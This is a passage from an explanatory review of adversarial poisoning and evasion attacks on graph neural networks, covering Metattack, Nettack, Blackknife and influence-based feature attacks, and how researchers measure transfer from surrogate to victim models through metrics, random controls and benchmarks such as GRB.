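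Metattack multiplies the meta-gradient by −1 for existing edges, since the attacker can only delete those, and flips the allowed node pair with the highest value. It then retrains the surrogate from new random weights before choosing the next flip. Changing 5% of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges takes 399 flips and about 40,000 training steps. The attack keeps Nettack's limit on the degree distribution and never leaves a node without links.

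### Guessed labels as a target

The attacker wants the victim to make mistakes on the unlabelled nodes, but doesn't know their classes and so can't compute the error there. One option is to maximise the error on the labelled nodes instead, because a model that can't fit its training data will probably do badly elsewhere. But a model can also fit its training labels perfectly and still generalise poorly, and this option misses that kind of damage.

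The stronger version of Metattack therefore trains the surrogate once on the clean graph and uses its predictions as labels for the unlabelled nodes. These pseudo-labels are used only in the attacker's loss L_atk. Each training run inside the attack still uses only the true labels of the labelled nodes, as the victim's training would.

Wrong guesses about labels seem to weaken the attack only a little. Zügner and Günnemann also ran Metattack with the true labels of all nodes, which no real attacker would have, and this clearly helped only on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs with two classes. There, a GCN's error after the attack was 25.6% with true labels and 22.5% with pseudo-labels. The figures were 21.0% and 24.5% on Cora-ML, and 34.2% and 34.6% on Citeseer.

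### What Metattack achieved in 2019

The experiments tested three kinds of victim model, each trained on the poisoned graph. The column network is another GNN that passes messages along edges. DeepWalk differs more from the surrogate because it learns node embeddings from random walks, without features or labels, and a separate classifier uses the embeddings to predict classes. The table shows the share of unlabelled nodes that each victim misclassified after 5% of the edges were changed. DICE, the heuristic that deletes links within classes and adds links between them, is included for comparison.

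| Dataset | Victim | Clean graph | DICE | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 16.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Cora-ML | Column network | 17.3% | 18.0% | 20.3% |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 20.3% | 22.8% | 28.1% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 28.5% | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| Citeseer | Column network | 28.3% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 34.8% | 39.1% | 34.6% |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 6.4% | 11.2% | 22.5% |
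| PolBlogs | Column network | 7.6% | 11.2% | 17.9% |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 5.3% | 10.2% | 59.0% |

The attack transferred to the column network on all three datasets but did less damage to it than to the GCN. The results for DeepWalk were erratic. On PolBlogs, its error was higher than the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes. On Citeseer, Metattack had no effect on it, while DICE raised its error by more than four percentage points. DICE had an advantage because it knew the true class of every node.

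On Citeseer, both GNNs did worse after the attack than a logistic regression that ignores the links.

Two further results suggest that most of the damage came through training. When Zügner and Günnemann used an ordinary gradient, which treats the trained weights as fixed, the attack raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 17.2%. They also poisoned a quarter of Cora-ML's edges and swapped weights between models trained on the clean and poisoned graphs. Weights learned on the clean graph were 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. Weights learned on the poisoned graph were only 52% accurate, even on the clean graph. Metattack's changes would therefore make a poor evasion attack, and a model trained before the attack and never retrained would lose little accuracy.

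The reason these particular edges do so much harm is less clear. About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML added edges, mostly between nodes of different classes, but DICE follows a similar pattern and did far less damage. The added edges also tended slightly to join nodes that were far apart and had few links. Zügner and Günnemann found no property that clearly distinguished the added edges from genuine ones, and left the question open.

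The exact meta-gradient needs a lot of memory because the attacker has to store every step of the training run. An approximation that uses less memory adds up ordinary gradients taken throughout training. It raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to between 21% and 22%, and it could also attack Pubmed, which has almost 20,000 nodes.

Researchers have since used the method for other tasks. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025), for example, uses meta-gradients to attack models that predict missing links. Other methods, such as SRLIM and MetaDist, aim to improve the surrogate. Geisler and colleagues found that cross-entropy wastes flips on nodes the model already gets wrong. This probably applies to Metattack too, so Metattack's 2019 figures may understate what an attacker could do with the same information.

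### Seeing only part of the graph

To test Nettack when the attacker knows only part of the graph, Zügner and colleagues built smaller graphs around each target. They started with the target's neighbours, then added the nodes two steps away, and so on until the graph reached a chosen size. They trained Nettack's surrogate and selected the changes using only this smaller graph. They then made the same changes in the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

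A direct attack did substantial damage when the attacker saw 10% of Cora-ML, or about 281 nodes, though it needed more changes than with the full graph. An influencer attack needed the attacker to see 75% of the graph, and it also needed extra changes. This fits the four-node example, in which an edge flips the prediction when it is attached to the target but not when it is attached to the target's neighbour. A direct attacker only has to find a few nodes that are strong evidence for another class. An influencer attack has a weaker effect on the target, so it probably needs a more accurate surrogate.

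The visible 10% was also the most useful part of the graph, because it included the target's whole neighbourhood. An attacker who could see 281 nodes chosen at random would be worse off.

Zügner and Günnemann ran a similar test on Metattack. The attacker saw the labelled nodes and some of their neighbours, 30% of all nodes in total, and could change 10% of the edges. The GCN's error on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 21.2%. On Citeseer, it rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%, which is within the measurement uncertainty, but the column network's error rose by about three points. The evidence that Metattack works when the attacker sees only part of the graph is mixed.

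### Choosing nodes from the links alone

An attacker can also carry out part of an attack without a surrogate. In Ma and colleagues' 2021 influence-maximisation attack, the attacker first chooses which nodes to alter, using only the graph's links, and then adds the same change ε to the features of each chosen node.

The choice of nodes rests on a simplification. If every ReLU in a GCN switches on independently with the same probability, the model's average output is a linear function of the features. Altering the nodes in a set S then affects node j in proportion to Σ Bⱼᵢ, summed over the nodes i in S. Here Bⱼᵢ is the probability that a random walk of L steps from j ends at i. The model misclassifies j if

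Σ Bⱼᵢ > θⱼ

where the threshold θⱼ is j's margin divided by how strongly ε pushes towards the wrong class. For example, if j has a margin of 0.2 and ε would lower it by 10 at full influence, the altered nodes need a combined influence above 0.02.

The condition has the same form as a standard problem in the study of social networks, which is to find the few people who can spread a message to the most others. The attacker doesn't know the thresholds, because they depend on the victim's weights. Ma and colleagues therefore assume that the thresholds follow a simple distribution and maximise the expected number of errors. With a uniform distribution, this amounts to maximising

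Σⱼ min(Σ Bⱼᵢ, a)

The attack counts influence on a node only up to a cap a, set at 0.01 in the experiments. Once one altered paper supplies 0.01 of influence on its neighbour, a second altered paper nearby gains nothing from that neighbour, so the attack chooses nodes spread across the graph. Each added node also contributes less than it would have earlier, a property called submodularity. This property guarantees that picking the best node one at a time gives a result reasonably close to that of the best set.

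In the main experiment, the attacker could alter 1% of the nodes (27 in Cora), but none of the best-connected 10%. The table gives accuracy on Cora. All the attacks make the same feature change and differ only in how they choose the nodes. JK-Net is a seven-layer GNN that combines the outputs of its layers.

| Victim | No attack | Random nodes | Most influence, no cap | Most influence, with cap |
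|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.5% | 77.6% | 75.7% | 68.8% |
| GAT | 87.7% | 71.5% | 69.6% | 55.9% |
| JK-Net | 85.9% | 70.5% | 75.0% | 56.5% |

Altering random nodes caused about half the damage of the full attack, so about half the effect comes from the feature change and the rest from choosing nodes well. Without the cap, the chosen nodes were little better than random ones for the GCN and GAT, and worse than random for JK-Net. The walk had four steps in every case, although the GCN and GAT have two layers and JK-Net seven, so in practice the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's depth.

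The feature change is harder to describe as black-box. In a real attack, it would come from knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that age affects income. For the benchmark graphs, Ma and colleagues trained 20 GCNs with labels and averaged their gradients to find the 2% of features that mattered most. These GCNs are in effect surrogates. Their random data splits differed from the victims', but each split uses 60% of the nodes for training, so the surrogates and victims must have shared many training labels. The attack as tested is therefore closer to gray-box, even though the choice of nodes is black-box and query-free.

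The attack also added or subtracted 10 for each chosen feature, a very large change given that a word entry in Cora normally lies between 0 and 1. No real abstract would produce such a value. The comparison between ways of choosing nodes is still fair, but an attacker who has to write plausible text should expect much less damage.

### Blackknife and the view from one step away

Blackknife, the evasion attack by Gao and colleagues on heterogeneous graphs, uses the targets' own links and true labels. One of the test graphs is IMDB, where films link to actors and directors and the model predicts a film's genre.

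The surrogate is a GNN with separate weights for each type of link. The attacker joins the visible neighbourhoods of all the targets into one graph and trains the surrogate on it with the targets' labels. Two target films may share an actor, so the joined graph can contain some information from two steps away, even though the attacker never sees the actor's other films.

Each change swaps one link for another of the same type. For example, replacing an actor in a film leaves the film with as many actors and directors as before, so the targets' degrees look normal when checked. Blackknife runs PGD on the surrogate to find damaging swaps, then keeps the changes with the highest values instead of sampling random graphs.

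Two extra terms in the objective make the swaps harder to detect. One penalises replacing a neighbour with a node whose features are less similar to the target's. The other uses a second model, trained during the attack to distinguish altered neighbourhoods from clean ones, and rewards swaps that this model classifies as clean. The attack also limits new links to the 5% of nodes of the right type whose features are closest to those of the target's existing neighbours.

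The experiments targeted 10% of the papers, films or authors in each dataset, changing the links of one target at a time. The success rate is the share of initially correctly classified targets that the victim model misclassified after the attack. The results below are for Blackknife, with up to three swaps, against HGT, a transformer for heterogeneous graphs. The figures for random swaps are calculated from the differences that Gao and colleagues report.

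| Dataset | Random swaps | Blackknife | After removing dissimilar links | With a detector for altered neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM (papers) | 31.8% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 64.7% |
| DBLP (authors) | 41.0% | 69.0% | 68.2% | 51.0% |
| IMDB (films) | 38.8% | 63.0% | 54.2% | 44.8% |

Random swaps alone misled 32% to 41% of the targets, so on DBLP and IMDB they account for more than half of Blackknife's success rate. The surrogate adds the most over random swaps on ACM, less on DBLP and the least on IMDB. Gao and colleagues also trained a separate model on one-step neighbourhoods, and its accuracy followed the same order: it correctly classified 92% of test papers on ACM, 79% of authors on DBLP and 56% of films on IMDB. With only three datasets this could be chance, but a local surrogate would plausibly work best where a node's immediate neighbours reveal the most about its class.

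Removing dissimilar links defeated the attack in the four-node example but hardly affected Blackknife on ACM and DBLP. The penalty on dissimilar neighbours can't be the main reason, since the links added on those two datasets usually passed a similarity check even without the penalty. The main reason is probably the restricted list of candidates.

Blackknife had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons across five victim architectures, three datasets and three budgets. The other attacks could make the same number of individual link changes. Three of Blackknife's four losses were against SeHGNN on ACM, where HGAttack misled 95% of targets at the largest budget and Blackknife misled 76%. HGAttack has access to more of the graph, which may have helped it there, but it did much worse than Blackknife against the other four victims on ACM.

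A Blackknife attacker observes little about each target node but observes many of them. The surrogate learns from the labels and links of a tenth of all nodes of the targeted type, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less suitable when the attacker can observe only a few nodes. Someone who controls a single account would not have enough data to train the surrogate.

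## How is transfer from surrogate to victim measured?

Researchers measure transfer by designing a change to the graph using a surrogate model, then counting the errors it causes in victim models. The result depends on the formula, the choice of victims and the baseline used for comparison. In Nettack's results on Cora-ML, for example, adding edges at random did between a third and a half as much damage as Nettack.

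### The procedure and the matrix it fills

A transfer test has five steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the data the attacker may use.
2. Design the change on the surrogate, within the budget.
3. Freeze the altered graph.
4. Train each victim separately, on the clean graph for evasion or on the altered graph for poisoning.
5. Compare each victim's predictions on the clean and altered graphs.

Freezing the altered graph before testing it on the victim prevents the victim's outputs from influencing the attack's design. If researchers make several altered graphs and report the one that does best against the victim, the attack has in effect used queries.

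When several architectures serve as both surrogate and victim, the results form a matrix with one row per surrogate and one column per victim. Each row shows how well one surrogate's attacks transfer, and each column shows how much the attacks from each surrogate damage one victim. High damage throughout a column may only mean that the victim is fragile, so it helps to add a row for the clean graph and another for random changes of the same size.

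In a table with a row for each source model and a column for each victim, the source and victim on the diagonal have the same architecture. If they also have the same weights, the cell is a white-box result, not a transfer result. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports such a row for attacks designed on the image classifier ResNet-50. One iterative gradient attack misled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, but misled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5% and a vision transformer on 7.5%.

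Attack success rates on the diagonal can be much lower if the researcher tests the attack on a second copy of the source, trained from new random weights. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 101 copies of the image classifier VGG-19 on the same data, with only the initial weights differing. They designed altered images that misled one copy, and on average each image misled 36% of the other 100. A matrix with white-box results on the diagonal and transfer results elsewhere therefore exaggerates the importance of architecture, because part of the gap comes from the weights alone.

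### What the measures count

In the table, A₀ is a victim's accuracy on the clean graph, A₁ is its accuracy after the transferred attack, and A* is its accuracy after an attack designed on that victim. The victim's class probabilities are p, and the correct class is y.

| Measure | Formula | More damage or transfer means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack | A₁ | A lower value |
| Relative accuracy drop | (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ | A higher value |
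| Attack success rate | Nodes right before and wrong after / nodes right before | A higher value |
| Classification margin | p_y − highest p of any other class | A lower value, and an error below 0 |
| Damage ratio | Victim's A₀ − A₁ / surrogate's A₀ − A₁ | A higher value |
| Adversarial transferability rate (ATR) | (A₁ − A*) / A* | A lower value |

The same attack can produce different numbers under different metrics. Suppose a victim classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly, and the attack breaks 20 of those predictions but corrects five others. Accuracy falls to 65%, a relative drop of 19%. The success rate is 25%, because the attack broke 20 of the 80 correct predictions and the five corrections aren't counted. Wang and colleagues define success for their image benchmark as the share of all attacked examples that the victim gets wrong. Here that would be 35%, since it includes the 15 nodes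 that were wrong both before and after the attack.

Those initial errors can account for most of a measured success rate. In the image benchmark, most of the gradient attacks, weak and strong alike, have a "success rate" of about 40% against an adversarially trained classifier, most likely because it already gets many of the clean images wrong.

The margin also captures changes that don't flip a prediction. If the correct class falls from 0.60 to 0.46 and the strongest wrong class rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.01. This attack counts as a failure in the success rate, although it might have flipped the prediction of a slightly different victim. Margins are harder than success rates to compare between architectures, because some models give more extreme probabilities than others.

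The damage ratio has the surrogate's damage in the denominator, so a weak attack can score well. In the image benchmark, a single-step gradient attack misled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 49.2% of images and the victim, VGG-16, on 54.6%. A stronger attack, GRA, misled them on 97.5% and 84.6%. With these error rates in place of accuracy drops, the ratio is 1.11 for the weak attack and 0.87 for GRA, even though GRA misled the victim far more often. The ratio measures how much of an attack's strength carries over to another model, but an attacker would care more about the victim's error rate.

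*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ATR. Despite the metric's name, a lower ATR means more transfer. An ATR of zero means that the transferred attack does as much damage as one designed on the victim. A negative ATR means that it does more damage, so the attack designed on the victim can't have been the strongest possible.

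The ATR leaves out clean accuracy, so the same ATR can correspond to very different degrees of transfer. Suppose a victim is 60% accurate after a tailored attack and 66% accurate after a transferred one, giving an ATR of 0.10. The transferred attack did 70% of the tailored attack's damage if the victim's clean accuracy was 80%, but only 14% if it was 67%.

This makes the ATRs of different victims hard to compare. Wu and colleagues report that Metattack, with a budget of 5% of the edges, lowered a GCN's accuracy on Amazon Photo, a network of products bought together, from 87.0% to 74.1%. The accuracy of GIN, another GNN architecture, fell only from 29.6% to 28.3%. If these figures are the baselines for the ATR, a transferred attack that had no effect would score 0.17 on the GCN and 0.05 on GIN, and the second score looks like nearly perfect transfer. A better measure would be the share of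 the tailored attack's damage that the transferred attack achieves, (A₀ − A₁) / (A₀ − A*), if the tailored attack does enough damage for the division to be meaningful.

### Nettack's transfer table

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack's changes on a GCN, a column network and DeepWalk. They chose 40 targets in each of five data splits and trained the victims on the altered graph. The budget for each target was its number of links plus two.

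The random control adds edges between the target and randomly chosen nodes of other classes. The table gives the share of Cora-ML targets that each victim still classified correctly, followed by the relative drops calculated from those shares.

| | GCN | Column network | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| After random edges | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| After Nettack | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
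| Relative drop, Nettack | 98.9% | 79.8% | 97.6% |
| Relative drop, random edges | 32.2% | 38.1% | 43.9% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 66.7 | 41.7 | 53.7 |

Nettack transfers to DeepWalk almost as well as to the GCN when transfer is measured by the relative drop, even though DeepWalk doesn't use features or pass messages along edges. After subtracting the drop caused by random edges (the control), DeepWalk is 13 points behind the GCN. Random edges hurt DeepWalk more than the GCN, so less of the damage to DeepWalk depends on which edges Nettack chooses.

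Subtraction also has a weakness. Nettack left almost no correct predictions on either model, but random edges left fewer on DeepWalk (0.46) than on the GCN (0.61), so Nettack had less room to improve on them for DeepWalk. The control can instead be used to calculate the share of correct predictions left by random edges that Nettack removes. This is 98% for the GCN (0.60 of 0.61) and 96% for DeepWalk (0.44 of 0.46), so the two look alike again. A smaller budget, at which neither victim was close to zero, would distinguish them better. The column network comes last by either method.

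The attack also differs between columns. DeepWalk can't process features, so Zügner and colleagues attacked it by changing only edges. Nettack could also alter features when attacking the other two victims.

### What the random control knows

The control is only partly random, because it uses class labels to avoid linking a target to nodes of its own class. It is also a strong attack. Its budget is the target's original number of links plus two, so every target gains more neighbours from other classes than it had in total before.

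The labels probably make little difference on Cora-ML. It has seven classes of similar size, so about 86% of randomly chosen nodes would belong to a different class from the target anyway. The labels matter more on PolBlogs, which has only two classes, because an attacker without them would choose a blog of the target's class about half the time.

On PolBlogs, the random-edge control did more damage than a simple gradient attack. The GCN classified 93% of the targets correctly on the clean graph, 41% after the gradient attack and 36% after random edges. DeepWalk classified 37% correctly after the gradient attack and 30% after random edges. Without the control, the GCN's fall from 93% to 41% would look like strong transfer. Zügner and colleagues attribute the gradient attack's weakness to a mismatch between gradients, which describe very small changes, and the attack's changes, which add or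 remove whole edges. They found cases in which the gradient had the wrong sign. The large budget probably helps the control too, because the attacker could make about 29 changes for an average blog, which has about 27 links.

A control should also have the same limits as the attack. Nettack's influencer version, which cannot change the target directly, left 67% of Cora-ML targets correctly classified by the GCN, compared with 61% for random edges, but the random edges were attached to the target itself. A fair control for an influencer attack would add random edges to the same neighbours that the attack can modify.

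Ngo and colleagues use a different baseline, L1D-RND, which chooses nodes by their degree and features and needs neither gradients nor a surrogate. Comparing an attack with L1D-RND shows what the surrogate adds over a simple rule. With one changed edge per target on Cora, L1D-RND misled an ordinary GCN on 13% of targets, about half as many as the weakest of the designed evasion attacks. Against defended models on the three citation networks, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings.

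### How much depends on the random seed?

A seed sets the random choices in training, including the initial weights. Katzir and Elovici measured its effect with image classifiers, giving their attacker everything except the victim's weights. For each altered image, they calculated

E[T] = (1/N) Σ Tⱼ

where Tⱼ is 1 if the image misleads victim j and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of victims, here 100. This average for a single example contains information that a success rate over all examples loses. If the overall rate is 50%, half the examples might mislead every victim, or every example might mislead half of them. An attacker who cares about one particular account needs to know which.

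With a small network trained on handwritten digits, the average over all altered images was only 8%. E[T] depended mostly on which digit the attacker started with. Its standard deviation was 0.02 among altered versions of the same digit, compared with 0.18 across all altered images. A researcher who tests different digits could therefore get a different transfer rate for the same two models.

The surrogate's own seed also mattered. Katzir and Elovici trained two VGG-19 surrogates that differed only in their initial weights, and ran matching attacks on both. The outcomes, success or failure, matched in 80% of cases. But many examples had failed against every victim, which counted as agreement. Without those examples, agreement fell to 27%. For attacks aimed at one particular wrong class, it fell from 82% to 14%.

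They conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a particular example will transfer, and that attackers who fear the consequences of failure have little to gain from transfer. The evidence supports this more strongly for their attack than for transfer in general. Their method finds altered images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a small difference between models reverses whether an image transfers. Nettack uses its whole budget, so its outcomes should depend less on the seed.

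Nettack's surrogate may also depend less on its random seed than VGG-19 does. If the attacker trains the surrogate's single weight matrix directly, training is logistic regression on mixed features, and different seeds should give similar predictions. The choice of labelled nodes probably matters more. For surrogates with hidden layers, though, the image results are a good reason to train several and report how much their attacks vary.

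### Other things that change the result

Zügner and colleagues chose 40 target nodes from the test nodes that their surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the highest margins, the 10 with the lowest and 20 at random. Many later papers copied this choice. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, including the 10 correctly classified nodes with the most links and the 10 with the fewest. The nodes with the most links were hard to attack, with average error rates of 5% to 28% on three citation networks, even though the victim models had no defence.

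This seems to contradict the 2018 result that only 5% of targets with more than 100 links were correctly classified after Nettack's changes. The results probably differ because Nettack's budget grew with the number of links, while Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five changes for every target. Five new links can outweigh the neighbours of a typical Cora paper, but not those of a paper with 100.

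The same attack method can have very different transfer rates depending on whether its budget is one edge, the target's degree plus two, or 5% of all edges. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack misled 33% of targets against retrained GCNs on Cora by changing one edge. With the larger budget used in 2018, 99% of targets on Cora-ML were misclassified. The datasets and targets also differ, but the budget probably accounts for most of the gap.

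The data split determines which labels the surrogate and victim learn from. In most gray-box tests, both learn from the same labels, which makes the surrogate more likely to make the same mistakes as the victim. Ngo and colleagues average over five random splits with three training runs on each, but the results still vary widely. Against GNNGuard on Cora, the success rates of seven evasion attacks were within about two points of each other, with standard deviations between 2.6 and 5.0 points, so we can't tell from these figures which attack is best.

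Retraining a victim model changes some of its predictions even if nobody alters the graph. The surrogate classified all of Nettack's targets correctly, but a GCN trained on the clean Cora-ML graph misclassified 10% of them. Predictions for low-margin targets are especially likely to flip by chance.

Retraining the victim could itself inflate poisoning results. Ngo and colleagues tested the defended model RUNG on Squirrel, a graph in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. With one changed edge per target, error rates ranged from 0.3% to 2.7% under evasion and from 6.3% to 20.5% under poisoning, where the victim retrains on the altered graph. Changing one of the graph's 217,073 edges seems unlikely to disturb training that much, so some of the increase probably comes from retraining alone. Researchers could measure how much by retraining the victim on the clean graph with new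 seeds and counting how many target predictions change.

**Hyperparameters** are settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate. An operator would normally tune them on validation data, but many papers attack a victim with fixed, untuned settings. Ngo and colleagues compared tuned and untuned victims and found that GIN's error rate under SGA, a poisoning attack, differed by about 15 points on average. Tuned victims were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but some were harder to attack on Pubmed. Testing only untuned victims can therefore make an attack look weaker or stronger than it would be against tuned ones.

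**Clean accuracy.** An attack may reduce a victim's accuracy only slightly because that accuracy was already low on the clean graph. On Amazon Photo, with a Metattack budget of 10% of the edges, Wu and colleagues found that GIN's accuracy fell from 29.6% to 27.4%, while APPNP's fell from 92.1% to 80.2%. Of the eight models they tested, GIN had the smallest relative drop, at 7%, but also the lowest accuracy after the attack. The small drop doesn't show that GIN is robust, since it misclassified about 70% of products on the clean graph.

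Accuracy measured on the clean graph can be unreliable. In Nettack's results on PolBlogs, DeepWalk classified 63% of the targets correctly on the clean graph and 91% after the influencer attack. An attack is unlikely to raise the victim's accuracy by 28 points, so the 63% is doubtful, as is any relative drop calculated from it.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Shared rules remove some of these differences. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (GRB; Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) provides fixed datasets, code and public leaderboards. It covers evasion attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy in inductive node classification. The attacker may either modify a limited share of the edges or inject a limited number of new nodes, each with a limited number of links and with features in a fixed range.

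In GRB, the attacker knows the whole graph and every label except those of the test nodes, but not the victim's architecture, parameters or defence. The attacker can also make a limited number of queries. Zheng and colleagues call this black-box access, but it is gray-box under the definitions used here because the attacker has the victim's training labels. The defender doesn't know which edges or nodes the attacker will add, and may use any defence.

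In GRB, the attacker can't alter the training graph. Zheng and colleagues object to the usual requirement that a poisoned graph look like the original, because a defender who has the original can train on it, and one who doesn't has nothing to compare the altered graph with. They argue that a change should count as unnoticeable only if the defender couldn't detect it with the information available, and they keep GRB's limits simple until better detection methods exist.

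To control for degree, GRB removes the 5% of nodes with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, then divides the rest into three equal groups. It draws one test set from each group, each with 10% of the nodes, and labels them easy, medium or hard to attack. On the largest of its five graphs, a citation network of 659,574 papers, the injection attack TDGIA lowered the average accuracy of the ten highest-ranked models by 6.7 points on the easy nodes, 1.9 on the medium ones and 0.5 on the hard ones. The drop was about 13 times as large on the easy nodes as on the hard ones.

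GRB also ranks each model by its accuracy under several attacks, sorted from lowest to highest. The i-th accuracy in that order has the weight

wᵢ = (1/i²) / Σⱼ (1/j²)

With five attacks and the clean graph, the lowest of the six accuracies gets 67% of the total weight. GAT's accuracy on the easy nodes of the same citation network was 42.4% under TDGIA and between 57% and 60% in the other five cases. The plain average is 55.7%, while the weighted score is 47.5%, which is closer to the worst case. The worst case matters more to a defender, but the ranking changes whenever somebody adds a stronger attack.

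The leaderboard includes a random control, which injects nodes with random links and features. On the full test set of the same network, this control lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points. FGSM and PGD, two gradient attacks designed on a surrogate, lowered it by 0.8 points. TDGIA, which also uses a surrogate, lowered it by 5.8 points. The FGSM and PGD results therefore provide no evidence that using a surrogate helped on this graph.

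GRB tests each attack against many defences, so attacks that work broadly score well. The scores don't show how well a defence would withstand an attack designed for it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues is the most direct successor to GRB. They note that GRB omits attacks on individual targets, poisoning, and the difference between graphs that mostly link nodes of the same class and graphs that don't. Their benchmark covers all three and tunes surrogates and victims over the same range of settings. It doesn't fully replace GRB, because it doesn't test node injection in its main experiments or on GRB's largest graphs. Only three of its seven attacks finished within the time limit on a graph of 169,343 nodes.

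Ngo and colleagues also went back to transductive training, where a model can look robust to evasion only because it has memorised the clean graph. GRB's inductive setting is therefore better for evaluating evasion attacks, while Ngo and colleagues' newer benchmark is more useful for poisoning and for attacks on single nodes.

### A checklist for reading a transfer claim

1. Find the formula for success, and check whether it counts nodes that the victim already got wrong.
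2. Compare the victim's accuracy before and after the attack, using figures from the same set of runs.
3. Look for a random control with the same budget and the same limits as the attack, and check whether it uses labels.
4. On the diagonal of a source-by-target matrix, check whether the victim has the surrogate's weights or its own.
5. Convert the budget into changes per target, and compare it with the number of links a target has.
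6. Check who chose the targets, and how many of them have low margins or few links.
7. For poisoning, look for a victim retrained on the clean graph, which shows how many predictions change without an attack.
8. Count the splits and seeds, including the surrogate's, and compare the gap between attacks with the spread between runs.
9. Check whether the researchers tuned the victim, and whether the surrogate learned from the same labels.

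## Between which architectures do attacks transfer, and why?

Attacks transfer best between models that combine a node's neighbours in similar ways. An edge attack designed on one GCN damages another GCN almost as much as an attack designed on that second model. It does less damage to models that give little weight to dissimilar neighbours, and changing edges alone has little effect on a language model that relies mostly on each node's text. The best-supported explanation is that most edge attacks link dissimilar nodes, and such links affect many GNNs in the same way.

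### From one GCN to another

Two models are most alike when they share an architecture and differ only in their weights. Hou and colleagues designed PGD evasion attacks on a two-layer GCN and tested the altered graphs on a range of victim models, most of which they also attacked directly. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 20% of the edges, the transferred attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.0% to 62.1%, and the direct attack lowered it to 60.9%. The drop from the transferred attack was therefore 95% as large as the drop from the direct attack, and on Citeseer it was 93% as large.

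An MLP, which ignores the edges, scored 65.0% on Cora-ML. An attacker without the victim's weights could therefore leave the operator with worse results than discarding the graph would have.

Katzir and Elovici found much weaker transfer between copies of an image classifier, but their images barely crossed the surrogate's decision boundary. The GCN figures are also averages over all test nodes, so they don't show whether the attack misled both models about the same nodes.

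### Ordinary graph networks

Wu and colleagues ran Metattack on several GNN architectures, allowing it to change up to 5% of the edges, and tested the graphs it produced for each model on the others. They measured transfer by the ATR, where a lower value means more transfer. Attacks designed on GAT transferred best, and those designed on most other models transferred weakly. GCN was easy to attack, while GAT and APPNP were the hardest.

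The ATR's main fault doesn't affect the result for GAT as a source. For any one victim, the accuracy after a tailored attack is the same whichever source the attacker uses, so a lower ATR means lower accuracy after the transferred attack. But the result comes from one attack method at one budget. Hou and colleagues' accuracy tables use only a GCN as the source, so they can't be used to check it.

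Comparisons between victims are less reliable, because the ATR leaves out clean accuracy. If the paper's Metattack results on Cora are the tailored ones, a transferred attack with no effect would score 0.055 on the GCN, 0.076 on APPNP and 0.078 on GAT, so the GCN would look the easiest of the three to attack even if nothing transferred. This can't explain the whole ranking, because ChebNet would have the highest no-effect score, 0.096, but it wasn't among the hardest victims.

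The matrix can be checked against the results of Hou and colleagues, who used a GCN to generate their attacks. At a 20% budget on Cora-ML, GAT lost 14.0 points, compared with 22.9 for the GCN, which agrees with the matrix. APPNP lost 21.9 points, almost as many as the GCN, which seems to contradict it.

Most of this disagreement comes from the measure. The tailored attack did more damage to APPNP than to the GCN, so the transferred attack achieved a smaller share of the tailored attack's damage on APPNP (84%) than on the GCN (95%). The share for GAT was 76%. Calculating the ATR from the same paper's results at a 5% budget gives 0.009 for the GCN, 0.029 for APPNP and 0.034 for GAT. Wu and colleagues found the same order, even though their attack poisons the training data and this paper's PGD attack changes the graph after training. APPNP is a hard target in the sense that a GCN-based attacker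 misses some of its weaknesses, but APPNP still loses a lot of accuracy.

GAT's resistance to transferred attacks does not make it robust. When Hou and colleagues attacked single nodes directly, with a budget of 20% of each target's degree, GAT kept 30.7% accuracy on Cora-ML, against 40.7% for the GCN, and 15.3% on Citeseer, against 44.7%. GAT's results varied by 16 to 18 points between data splits, but they give no sign of an advantage. Ma and colleagues' attack on features also did more damage to GAT than to the GCN.

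The matrix lacks a random control, which would make it easier to interpret. In separate tests on Cora, Wu and colleagues found that random changes to 5% of the edges lowered the GCN's score by 1.2 points, GAT's by 2.5 and APPNP's by 3.0. Metattack lowered them by 3.8, 5.5 and 5.4. Random changes alone may therefore account for more than half of APPNP's loss under Metattack, and some of the weak transfers in the matrix may do no more damage than random changes would. Even this comparison is uncertain, because GraphSAGE scored six points higher after the random changes than on the clean graph, which suggests that the runs differed in other ways.

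Their results for Nettack are harder still to interpret. With two changes per target on PubMed, the GCN classified 28% of targets correctly and SGC classified 75%, although SGC is almost the same model as Nettack's surrogate and so ought to be the easiest victim. On Cora, GAT's accuracy on the attacked targets was 82%, above its clean accuracy of 76% on the whole test set. The targets were probably easier than average, so the clean test accuracy can't serve as a baseline for the damage.

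### Models with built-in defences

A defence widens the gap because the surrogate lacks it. The table shows Hou and colleagues' results on Cora-ML with 20% of the edges changed. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | After an attack designed on a GCN | After an attack designed on the victim | Share of tailored damage that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
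| GCN | 85.0% | 62.1% | 60.9% | 95% |
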